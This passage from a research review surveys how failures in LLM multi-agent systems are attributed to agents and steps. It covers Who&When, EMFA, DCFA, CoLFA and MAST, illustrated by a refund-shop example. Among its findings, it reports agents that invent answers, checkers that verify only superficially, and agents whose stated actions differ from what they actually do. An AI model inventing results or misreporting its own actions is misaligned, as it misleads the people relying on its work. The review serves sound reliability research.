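| 1 | Planner | Looks up the policy on toasters | The shop still pays £95 |
| 2 | Planner | Notices, and finds the policy on kettles | No mistake to correct |
| 3 | Planner | Writes "Refund the order, £95" | The shop pays £40 |
| 4 | Checker | Approves the note without comparing it with the complaint | The planner has to rewrite the note, and the shop pays £40 |
| 5 | Refund agent | Pays £95, as the approved note says | No mistake to correct |
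| 6 | Planner | Tells the customer that £95 is on its way | The shop has already paid £95 |

Steps 3 and 4 both qualify, so step 3 is the decisive error and the planner is the responsible agent.

The last column depends on what the agents would have done after the correction. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, every later action changes as needed "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, that would make the harmless search in step 1 decisive, because a run that is correct from step 1 onwards must succeed. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the run continue from the corrected step, and the table follows that reading.

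Now suppose the bank is also slow, and the refund agent pays the £95 twice. Correcting only the note leaves two payments of £40, and preventing only the second payment leaves one payment of £95. No single correction gets the customer exactly £40, so no step is decisive.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to such cases by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. The shop has overpaid by £150. Correcting the note would cut that to £40 and correcting the repeat would cut it to £55, so the planner is responsible. If the order had been worth £75, correcting the note would still leave £40 overpaid, but correcting the repeat would leave £35, so the refund agent would be responsible. Which agent is blamed therefore depends on the price of the other items on the order, which has nothing to do with either mistake.

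Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, 2026) attribute a failure to the earliest step at which it becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch an error, that step is the one where the agent misses it. In the original six-step run, it is the checker's approval. Two published definitions therefore lead to different agents for the same run.

### The Who&When study

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs in a dataset called Who&When. The tasks were questions that required web searches and other tools. In 126 runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of agents for each question. The other 58 used Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team. The CaptainAgent runs averaged 8.7 steps, and the Magentic-One runs averaged 51.6.

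Three experts divided the runs among themselves and named an agent, a step and a reason for each failure. They discussed the cases they were unsure of until they agreed, then checked one another's labels. This took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run.

The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the agent and step responsible for each failure, using three methods. In the first, it read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first step it considered a mistake. In the third, binary search, it chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error and repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which a method identifies the same agent as the experts, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the same step. The table shows the results when GPT-4o was not given the correct answer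 to the question.

| Method | CaptainAgent: agent | CaptainAgent: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On the CaptainAgent runs, a random guess found the step responsible for the failure more often than any of the three methods. Providing the task's correct answer raised the step-by-step method's step accuracy to 25.5% on those runs, but made little difference to step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs. On the longest logs, step accuracy was close to zero for all three methods.

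Reading the whole log worked best for identifying the agent responsible for the failure, probably because the model could see what each mistake led to. In the step-by-step method, the model has to judge each step before it sees what followed.

### Progress in 2026

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not use such logs to reliably trace at least 21% of the failures to their source. In April 2026 they released TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs whose logs also include each agent's instructions, context and tool results.

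A GPT-4o agent that could open individual steps identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of failures and the responsible step in 30.3% when it had the full record and the right answer. With outputs alone, it reached 54% and 17%. The 13-percentage-point difference in step accuracy is what the paper describes as a 76% gain, in relative terms.

Chen and colleagues also replayed runs from up to three suspected steps, with an instruction to avoid the mistake, and this raised step accuracy to 33.3%. They watched only the three steps after each correction, so they tested whether the agents' behavior improved briefly, but not whether the run would have succeeded.

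Other groups tried to get more information from the original logs. In DCFA (Wang and colleagues), a model links two steps if the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. DCFA then estimates how much closer each correction would bring the final answer to the right one. EMFA (Liao and colleagues) traces how an error spreads. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works back from the final answer through handoffs and repeated details, such as numbers and quotations, and shows the model only the linked steps and a short overview of the run.

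| Method | Model | Knows the right answer | CaptainAgent: agent; step | Magentic-One: agent; step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once (2025) | GPT-4o | No | 51.1%; 13.5% | 53.4%; 3.5% |
| DCFA, as published | DeepSeek-R1 671B | Yes | not reported; 53.2% | not reported; 22.4% |
| DCFA, rerun for the CoLFA study | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | 52.4%; 40.5% | 60.3%; 31.0% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | No | 66.7%; 50.0% | 74.1%; 32.8% |
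| CoLFA | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | 65.9%; 52.4% | 62.1%; 27.6% |
| CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 71.4%; 52.4% | 65.5%; 32.8% |

Over all 184 runs, EMFA and CoLFA each find about 45% of the decisive steps. This is a large improvement on 2025 results, but the ranking at the top is uncertain. On the 58 Magentic-One runs, EMFA found the decisive step in two more runs than CHIEF, the previous best method. With that few runs, chance alone could move a score of 32.8% by about 12 points either way.

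Rerunning a method also doesn't always reproduce its published score. CHIEF's reported step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs was 29.3%, but Luo and colleagues measured 13.8% and 10.3% with two newer models. They did not rerun EMFA, but in tests by Liao and colleagues it did worse with three newer models than with GPT-4o, falling to about 40% on the CaptainAgent runs. EMFA's prompts may suit GPT-4o particularly well.

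Some of the progress required only a plain prompt. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave recent models such a prompt and scored them on about half of the Who&When runs. GPT-5.6 Terra found the step responsible for the failure in 52.4% of the CaptainAgent runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the Magentic-One runs (11 of 28).

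A better model doesn't improve results with every prompt, though. With the original whole-log prompt, each of the three models that Luo and colleagues tried, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, found the right step in only two of the 58 Magentic-One runs. Sonnet found it in 17 runs with A2P, which also uses a single pass through the log but guides the model's reasoning.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models hold information they don't express. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations at the end of each step and scores how likely the step is to be decisive. On the CaptainAgent runs, Qwen 7B identified 12.7% of the decisive steps when asked directly, while a probe of the same model identified 47.6%. The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap". The comparison favours the probe, which learned from labelled runs in the same dataset and may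 have picked up the experts' labelling habits, such as a preference for certain positions in the run.

### How error-propagation modelling works

EMFA has the highest published step accuracy on the full dataset among methods that aren't given the right answer. It would handle the six-step refund run as follows.

1. A model works out from the customer's request what a successful run must achieve, then looks through the last five steps for the latest one that answers the request. That is step 6, the message about £95.
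2. The model groups the steps into subtasks and links each step that produces information to the steps that use it. The note in step 3 leads to the approval, the payment and the message.
3. The method follows these links back from step 6 to collect everything that fed into it. The model then reads the collected steps in order and marks where an error enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected. The wrong search in step 1 drops out here. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.
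4. The model keeps at most two suspects from the spreading errors and two from the loops. The refund run has no loops, so the suspects are steps 3 and 4.
5. The model judges, for each suspect, whether a minimal repair would have led to success. If several would, fixed rules about responsibility break the tie, and the method would probably choose the author of the faulty note.

Tracing how errors spread matters most. Without it, step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs fell from 32.8% to 1.7%. Searching for loops mattered more on the CaptainAgent runs, where removing it cut step accuracy from 50.0% to 33.3%.

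The method never reruns the agents, so its final judgement is a model's opinion about how a hypothetical run would have gone. The experts who labelled Who&When also made their judgements without rerunning the agents. The rules about responsibility may bring the method's answers closer to the experts' conventions without making it better at finding the cause.

### Why the step is harder to find than the agent

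A method that identifies the right step also identifies the right agent, but it can name the right agent and miss the step. For example, if the orchestrator is at fault and took 20 of the 50 steps in a run, choosing any of those 20 counts as correct for agent accuracy.

Errors made later in a run also leave more visible traces. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 8% when the decisive step was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad plan can look reasonable until several searches based on it have failed, and by then the failed searches look like the problem.

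Luo and colleagues also tested CoLFA on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. It found the exact step in 22% to 24% of the runs and came within five steps in 33% to 36%, so most of its wrong answers were more than five steps off.

### Whether people agree on the decisive step

Step accuracy measures agreement with human labels, so it also depends on how good the labels are. The annotators of Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their cases. The final labels record a consensus reached after discussion, so they don't show how often independent readers would have agreed.

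Chen and colleagues measured agreement among their three annotators before any discussion, using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They also report that the annotators divided the runs evenly among themselves, so it is unclear how many runs more than one annotator labeled.

Annotators' agreement on the critical step varies greatly with the task. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators reached a kappa of 0.91 on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks. But on some runs from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the three each chose a different step. The shop's refunds resemble the customer-service tasks, and a written policy probably makes it easier to agree on what an agent should have done.

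Models also disagree when they label failures. *ReCast* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to label 1,496 failed runs. Their valid answers were unanimous for 766 runs, and two of the three agreed on another 346. The remaining 384, about a quarter, went to manual review. Unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks because different models make some of the same errors.

Some of the disagreement among annotators comes from poor logs, since two people who have to guess what an agent read may guess differently. Some also comes from poor definitions. In the refund run, two careful annotators could name different agents, the planner and the checker, if one applied Zhang's rule and the other applied Chen's.

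*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* shows that the step blamed for a failure can depend on how the question is worded. A Claude model re-read 88 of the Who&When runs and looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. Its answer matched the experts' decisive step in 40 runs and was earlier in 37, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the experts' step acted on.

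In the other 11 runs, the model chose a later step than the one the experts had labelled. The researchers checked these runs by hand and found that the agents had mostly repaired the labelled mistake, so those labels are probably wrong. The researchers did not measure how well the rest of the model's annotations agree with human ones.

Some failures have no single origin. In 34 of the 95 failed runs in the same study, a second, independent fault contributed to the failure. A more precise definition could make annotators choose the same step in such a run, but their choice would still leave out the other fault.

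Wang and colleagues describe a Who&When run in which errors built on one another. The agents had to find a character missing from a short program. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language, the orchestrator passed them on without checking, and an assistant invented an answer. DCFA identifies the invented answer as the decisive error. Anyone filling in an interface worksheet would also want to record that the definitions arrived incomplete.

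None of these studies had people label the same runs with and without the missing inputs. That experiment would show how much of the disagreement better logging could remove.

### Counting causes for an FMEA

Counting the agents and steps responsible for failures helps to estimate α in the criticality formula for hardware, where α is the share of failures that take a particular form. These datasets contain only failed runs, so the counts can't be used to estimate the failure rate λ. To estimate λ, the shop would also have to count its successful refunds.

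Even when a method misattributes individual failures, its totals of faults per agent can be useful. All three methods in the Who&When study correctly found that the web-browsing agent was most often at fault in Magentic-One. However, a method that always blamed that agent would have passed the same test. The errors are also unlikely to cancel out. If late mistakes are easier to find than early ones, the totals will overstate the faults of agents that act late and understate those of the planner.

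Another problem is that the label can name only an agent as the culprit, because Luo and colleagues treat a tool's output as part of the step that called the tool. When the payments tool reads 40 as pence, the failure must be attributed to an agent, probably the planner, and isn't counted in the "read differently" row.

Something similar happened in Who&When. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* searched the text of the Who&When logs and found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of them, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The experts had attributed 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator. The agent they blamed may already have made a mistake, but if the filter would have stopped the run anyway, correcting that agent alone would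 not have made the run succeed.

The rule of one culprit per run can also leave a row with no failures. Suppose the planner writes 50 wrong notes and the checker approves them all. Zhang and colleagues' definition attributes all 50 failures to the planner, while Chen and colleagues' definition attributes them all to the checker. Both agents need repair, but under either definition one of them has an occurrence of zero.

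*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) avoids this by labelling every step that contributed to a failure. It leaves out runs that failed only because an outside service timed out, since their cause is obvious. That makes sense in a test of attribution methods, but the shop should count those runs because a slow bank has its own row in the worksheet.

Researchers can plant errors in known locations, though these may be easier to find than the mistakes agents make on their own. Who&When Pro, a newer dataset used in *BLADE* (2026), contains both planted and natural failures.

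For natural failures, the strongest evidence comes from changing the suspected step and running the agents again. *Dittany* (2026) describes DoVer, a system that tests suspected causes this way. The formal definition treats the result as either success or failure, but agents vary from run to run, so one rerun proves little.

The shop could take a sample of its failed refunds and replay each one on a dummy account ten times unchanged, ten times with the planner's note corrected, and ten times with the checker's decision corrected. If a refund never succeeds unchanged but succeeds eight times with the corrected note and seven times with the corrected decision, the shop counts the failure in both rows. If neither correction helps much alone, the shop should try both together before it attributes the failure to either agent.

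## Are most recorded failures component faults, interface mismatches or emergent?

Failure attribution identifies an agent and a step, but not the kind of failure. Suppose the planner writes £95 instead of £40 at step 3. The label "planner, step 3" applies whether the planner misread a clear complaint, which is a component fault, or received a summary that omitted the price, which is probably an interface mismatch.

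No large published count appears to sort agent failures into component faults, interface mismatches and emergent failures. The nearest substitutes are the failure modes in MAST and the root causes that Shah and colleagues found in code repositories. Re-sorting these puts interface mismatches at between about 10% and 50% of the failures in MAST, depending on how generously one reads the labels, and between 43% and 94% of the causes in the repositories. Neither list has a category for emergent failures.

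### A rule for sorting failures

The definitions of the three kinds of failure suggest three tests, applied in order:

1. Give the part that went wrong correct and complete inputs, with nothing else running. If it still goes wrong, the failure is a component fault.
2. If it passes, run the two parts on either side of each interface together, and compare what the sender meant with what the receiver did. If they differ, the failure is an interface mismatch.
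3. If every part and every pair passes but the whole run still fails, the failure is emergent.

The retriever that returned a withdrawn policy has a component fault. When £40 becomes 40 pence between the planner and the payments tool, the failure is an interface mismatch. The four £40 refunds on one order involve neither problem, so that failure is emergent.

The order of the tests favours component faults, because a failure that involves both a component fault and an interface mismatch counts as a component fault. A bigger problem is that a dataset contains labels, not test results, so anyone sorting a label such as "step repetition" has to guess what the tests would have shown. The groupings below are such guesses, and the researchers who collected the data did not make them.

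### Sorting the failures in MAST

| Reading | MAST modes it adds | Why they might be interface mismatches | Added share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Fail to ask for clarification; information withholding; ignored other agent's input | One agent's knowledge did not affect what another did | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Middle | Loss of conversation history; conversation reset; unaware of termination conditions | The history or the stopping rule may never have reached the agent | 17.4% | 27% |
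| Broad | Premature termination; no or incomplete verification; incorrect verification | The checker may not have known what to check | 23.5% | 50% |
| Left out | Disobey task specification; disobey role specification; step repetition; task derailment; reasoning-action mismatch | The agent seems to have had what it needed | 50% | |

The true figure could be even lower than 9.6%, since an agent that receives a clear message and ignores it would fail the first test. Most of the increase to 27% comes from a single failure mode, unawareness of when to stop. That label doesn't distinguish cases where the agent's prompt stated the stopping condition, which are the agent's fault, from cases where the condition existed only in the orchestrator's code, which are mismatches.

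The 50% figure is probably too high. Cemri and colleagues found that many checkers made only superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, even though their prompts asked for thorough ones. So at least some of the verification failures are component faults.

The half that the table leaves out is also uncertain. ChatDev was asked to write a word game without a fixed word list, but it wrote one with a fixed list. Cemri and colleagues treat this as a flaw in how the system interprets specifications, but a model that follows instructions badly would produce the same program. Giving the same request to the programmer agent alone would help distinguish these explanations.

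Reasoning-action mismatch matters most here because it accounts for 13.2% of all failures and about two fifths of the category called inter-agent misalignment, even though it can occur with only one agent. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to a single agent that investigates computer outages. They found reasoning-action mismatches in 31% to 94% of runs, depending on the model.

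Some of these mismatches could still come from an interface. For example, if the harness fails to detect a tool call in an unfamiliar format, the trace looks as if the agent announced a refund but never made one.

Other researchers use the category names differently, which makes comparisons harder. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) use MAST's three categories in *MAESTRO*, a suite for testing multi-agent systems, but count the hallucinations of individual models as inter-agent misalignment. By the rule above, a hallucination in response to correct inputs is a component fault.

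### Sorting the causes in code repositories

Many of the root causes in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* describe a relation between two components, and therefore far more of them look like interface mismatches. The shares below are out of the 361 causes in the published counts.

| Reading | Root causes it adds | Added causes | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Data schema mismatches; model interface instability; external API instability | 155 | 43% |
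| Middle | Dependency drift | 79 | 65% |
| Broad | State management complexity; error propagation failures; configuration ambiguity; architectural coupling | 105 | 94% |
| Left out | Resource limits; credentials; concurrency; documentation drift | 22 | |

Dependency drift fits the definition of a mismatch, since the outside library and the code that calls it may each work as their developers intended. But nothing passes between agents when an installation fails, so the failure would not appear in a data-flow diagram of a refund pipeline. The 43% figure is therefore more useful to an analyst working from such a diagram.

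The figure for interface mismatches could still be too high. If the Haystack function that returned nothing was documented as returning a pair of values, it violated its own specification, and the failure was a component fault.

Shah and colleagues interpret their two largest causes, schema mismatches and dependency drift, as violated contracts between what a model generates and what ordinary software requires. Some examples don't fit that description, such as CrewAI's failed installation on Windows, which involved no language model.

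### Why the two counts disagree

The repository data omit faults that nobody noticed, and Shah and colleagues also removed user mistakes and problems that nobody could reproduce, using GPT-4.1 for the final screening. These exclusions are sensible in a study of code defects, but they remove many of the failures that language models cause. If a planner misreads one policy in 50, the error is hard to reproduce, and no change to CrewAI's code would fix it.

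The kind of software sampled also matters. Frameworks supplied 61% of the sampled faults and applications only 10%. Framework developers see the problems of people building with their framework, but they rarely see later failures in finished applications, such as a shop's AI assistant issuing wrong refunds.

MAST has the opposite gap. Its data come from execution traces, so they exclude frameworks that fail to install. Dependency drift accounts for 22% of the causes in the repositories but has no counterpart among MAST's 14 failure modes.

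Traces also reflect the tasks that researchers chose. ChatDev and MetaGPT, which both imitate a software company, produced 46% of the MAST traces, mostly by writing small programs such as games. Another 36% came from AG2, a framework run on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The researchers left out closed products such as Manus because their full traces aren't public. None of the tasks involves repeat interactions with real customers.

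The shares also changed as the dataset grew. Task verification makes up 23.5% of failures in the main results but 31.4% in the same paper's method diagram.

Incident reports from working systems are also biased, towards failures that show up on a bill. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 production incidents that covers token overruns, runaway loops, exhausted budgets and endless retries. An error such as a refund of 40 pence doesn't show up that way, so it is less likely to be reported.

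These records capture emergent failures least well. Nobody would file a GitHub issue about the four £40 refunds, because no code malfunctioned, and they would never appear in a benchmark run that covers a single task. If an emergent failure enters a dataset, an annotator has to give it the closest available label.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* shows how that can happen. The researchers tried to match three forecasting failures to MAST. They found no clean match for the agents that talked one another down to 35%, so they chose mode 2.4 as the closest. They describe that mode as agents converging on different interpretations of a target, but in MAST, 2.4 is information withholding. A group failure would therefore be counted as a fault in one agent's message. Neither count includes emergent failures, but we can't infer from this how common they are.

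### Changing only the model or only the design

Controlled comparisons can help identify the causes of failures without relying on the labels. If failures mostly come from weak models, a better model in the same system should remove them, whereas keeping the model and changing the design should help if they come from how the parts connect.

An appendix by Cemri and colleagues has the data for both comparisons. It covers 100 runs of each combination of two frameworks and two open models. The table gives the average number of failure modes per run and the share of each category. The last column applies the narrow and broad readings of an interface mismatch.

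| Framework and model | Modes per run | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification | Interface mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, CodeLlama 7B | 8.0 | 45% | 35% | 20% | 7–52% |
| ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 2.9 | 78% | 12% | 10% | 1–44% |
| MetaGPT, CodeLlama 7B | 5.8 | 52% | 24% | 24% | 9–52% |
| MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 2.1 | 24% | 15% | 61% | 8–70% |

Replacing CodeLlama with Qwen removed 63% of the recorded failures in both frameworks, while replacing ChatDev with MetaGPT removed about 27% with either model. The model mattered more than the framework, but the comparison is uneven because CodeLlama is less than a quarter of Qwen's size and the two frameworks share the same basic idea.

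The mix of failures varies far more than the total. Moving from ChatDev to MetaGPT raised the share of verification failures from 10% to 61% with Qwen but barely changed it with CodeLlama. Any single set of percentages for why multi-agent systems fail therefore depends heavily on which systems and models it covers. The weakest model also has the most influence on those percentages, because CodeLlama runs averaged 6.9 failure modes each and Qwen runs averaged 2.5.

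The tasks may matter as much. In another comparison by Cemri and colleagues, inter-agent misalignment made up about 60% of AG2's failures on school mathematics and 39% on olympiad problems. The researchers write that the easier problems produced much less misalignment, but their table shows slightly more per run on those problems. They also say they used GPT-4o throughout, but their list of traces shows several models for these benchmarks, so the tasks may not be the only difference.

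Sebin and colleagues ran a similar test with three newer models, using the same agent design for each, on ITBench, a set of simulated IT incidents in which the agent has to find the cause of an outage. Recall is the share of true causes that the agent named.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
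| Reasoning-action mismatch | 31% | 92% | 94% |
| Loss of conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| Incorrect verification, failed runs | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| Incorrect verification, successful runs | 14% | 43% | 50% |

The last two rows come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a study of the same kind of agent. Dividing the rates by the number of modes gives a rough idea of the mix. Incorrect verification rises from about 18% of recorded failures for the other two models to about 25% for Gemini 3 Flash, while reasoning-action mismatch falls from nearly 20% to 12%. With a better model, the mix therefore shifts towards verification, the category that the sorting rule handles worst.

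Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure. That is partly true by definition, because an agent that submits a wrong answer has usually accepted it first. Step repetition does not predict failure. It appeared in 71% of Gemini's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, and checking a metric twice is often good practice during an outage. Yet step repetition is the largest single failure mode in MAST, and a count of recorded failures includes every harmless repetition.

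Jha and colleagues present MAST failure shares as if they came from their own runs, but all 14 figures match those of Cemri and colleagues, who studied other systems and tasks. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Jha and colleagues' claim that their new design eliminates the categories behind more than two thirds of observed failures relies on these figures, so it has little support.

Their experiments are better evidence for the importance of design. In the standard agent, the model decides where to look next. In the new system, EoG, ordinary code chooses which service to examine, gathers the evidence and keeps the records, and the model only judges whether that service is the origin of the outage, a symptom or healthy. When a judgement changes, the code prompts the model to reconsider the neighbouring services. On average, EoG scored about seven times as high on a measure of getting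 the diagnosis right in most runs. EoG changes both what the model reads and who is in control, so the gain can't be attributed to either change alone.

Design changes don't help every model equally. Cemri and colleagues gave AG2 a separate problem solver, coder and verifier, then tested it six times on 200 mathematics exercises. Accuracy rose from 84.3% to 88.8% with GPT-4o, but by less than one percentage point with GPT-4, which could easily be chance.

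Ma and colleagues compared 12 multi-agent systems and found that the architecture often mattered more than the model for cost, speed and reproducibility, while larger models brought inconsistent gains. Cost, speed and reproducibility mostly describe how a system runs, so they don't show where failures begin. But the study also found that the way a system executes can greatly amplify a model's own failures. In that case the first error is a component fault, and the connections between components determine how much damage it does.

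### The case for weak models

Better models make fewer mistakes of nearly every kind, including those that look like poor teamwork. Replacing GPT-OSS-120B with Gemini 3 Flash halved the number of failure modes per failed run, with no change to the agent's design. *TRACE* analyzes about 10,000 runs by seven models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi K2.5, and attributes failures to missing skills such as self-awareness. Its categories cover acting on a plan, monitoring progress and judging the outcome.

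Classifying failures by a list of skills can only attribute them to missing skills, though, just as a list of schema problems can only find schema problems. Roig also found that a model's size alone did not predict how robust it was with tools, so a better model isn't simply a bigger one. Jha and colleagues found that when their agents missed a cause, the evidence was often absent from the context, and that agents seldom ignored evidence they had. A stronger model would search more thoroughly, which again makes it hard to separate component faults from interface mismatches. But even a very capable planner can't tell that "success, 40" means 40 pence if every message is consistent with pounds.

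The models in these tests are also weaker than the best models of late 2026. Component faults may well make up a smaller share of failures in a pipeline built on a current flagship model, but nobody seems to have published the figures.

### The case for bad interfaces

The repository data provide the strongest evidence for interface mismatches, since even the narrow reading attributes 43% of causes to mismatched formats and changing interfaces. Repairs also support this answer, because a clear error signal, a restored blocking condition and a full case record each improved results without a better model.

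But a successful repair at an interface doesn't prove that the failure began there. If a planner adds up refunds incorrectly, a payments tool that rejects any refund above the item's price can block the excessive ones without fixing the planner's arithmetic. The label "interface mismatch" is also easy to overapply, because almost any fault in connected software can be described as involving two components.

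Extra structure also fails to help reliably. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, combined 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and found that additional scaffolding, meaning the software around a model, does not consistently improve reliability. They grouped the reported errors into six clusters:

- tool calls and their parameters
- planning and constraints
- decline over long tasks
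- coordination between agents
- safety and security
- faults in the measurements themselves

The clusters are themes that recur across papers, so the list doesn't show how often each one occurs. The finding about scaffolding is only weak evidence against blaming interfaces, because new scaffolding adds interfaces and some of those will be bad.

Some evidence does point to the design of the connections as a source of failures. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, step repetition, lost history and conversation resets, as MAST defines them, require a shared process and don't arise when each agent holds its own context. These three modes make up about a fifth of the failures in MAST. Separate contexts cause other failures, though, so redesigning the connections may replace some failures with others.

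### The case for irreducible interaction

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* provides the best count in favour of this answer. It covers 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed medical, financial, coding and other problems over several rounds. Failures to recover from errors and to reach a sound decision outnumbered isolated mistakes in the first round, and many problems appeared only after the agents had read one another's answers. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more generally that interactions can produce failures no single component shows, so checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. Albayaydh and colleagues add that success on separate sub-tasks often doesn't carry over to the complete task.

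Small error rates per step add up over a long run, which is enough to explain the last point. The study of discussions includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often discussion corrected a bad start. Most of its failures probably wouldn't count as emergent either. An agent that gives up a correct answer because two others disagree has arguably failed at its own job, and an analyst could reproduce the mistake by showing that agent the same two messages.

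Truly emergent failures may still be common, with nobody having been able to see them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites cases from older systems, such as a prediction that changes the behaviour it was meant to predict. These cases show that the mechanism is real, but they don't give a rate for language-model agents. To measure that rate, researchers would have to follow a deployed pipeline for months and start from its losses, including those with no logged error. For the shop, they would check every refund against the bank statement and the order, then run the three tests on each refund that should not have happened.
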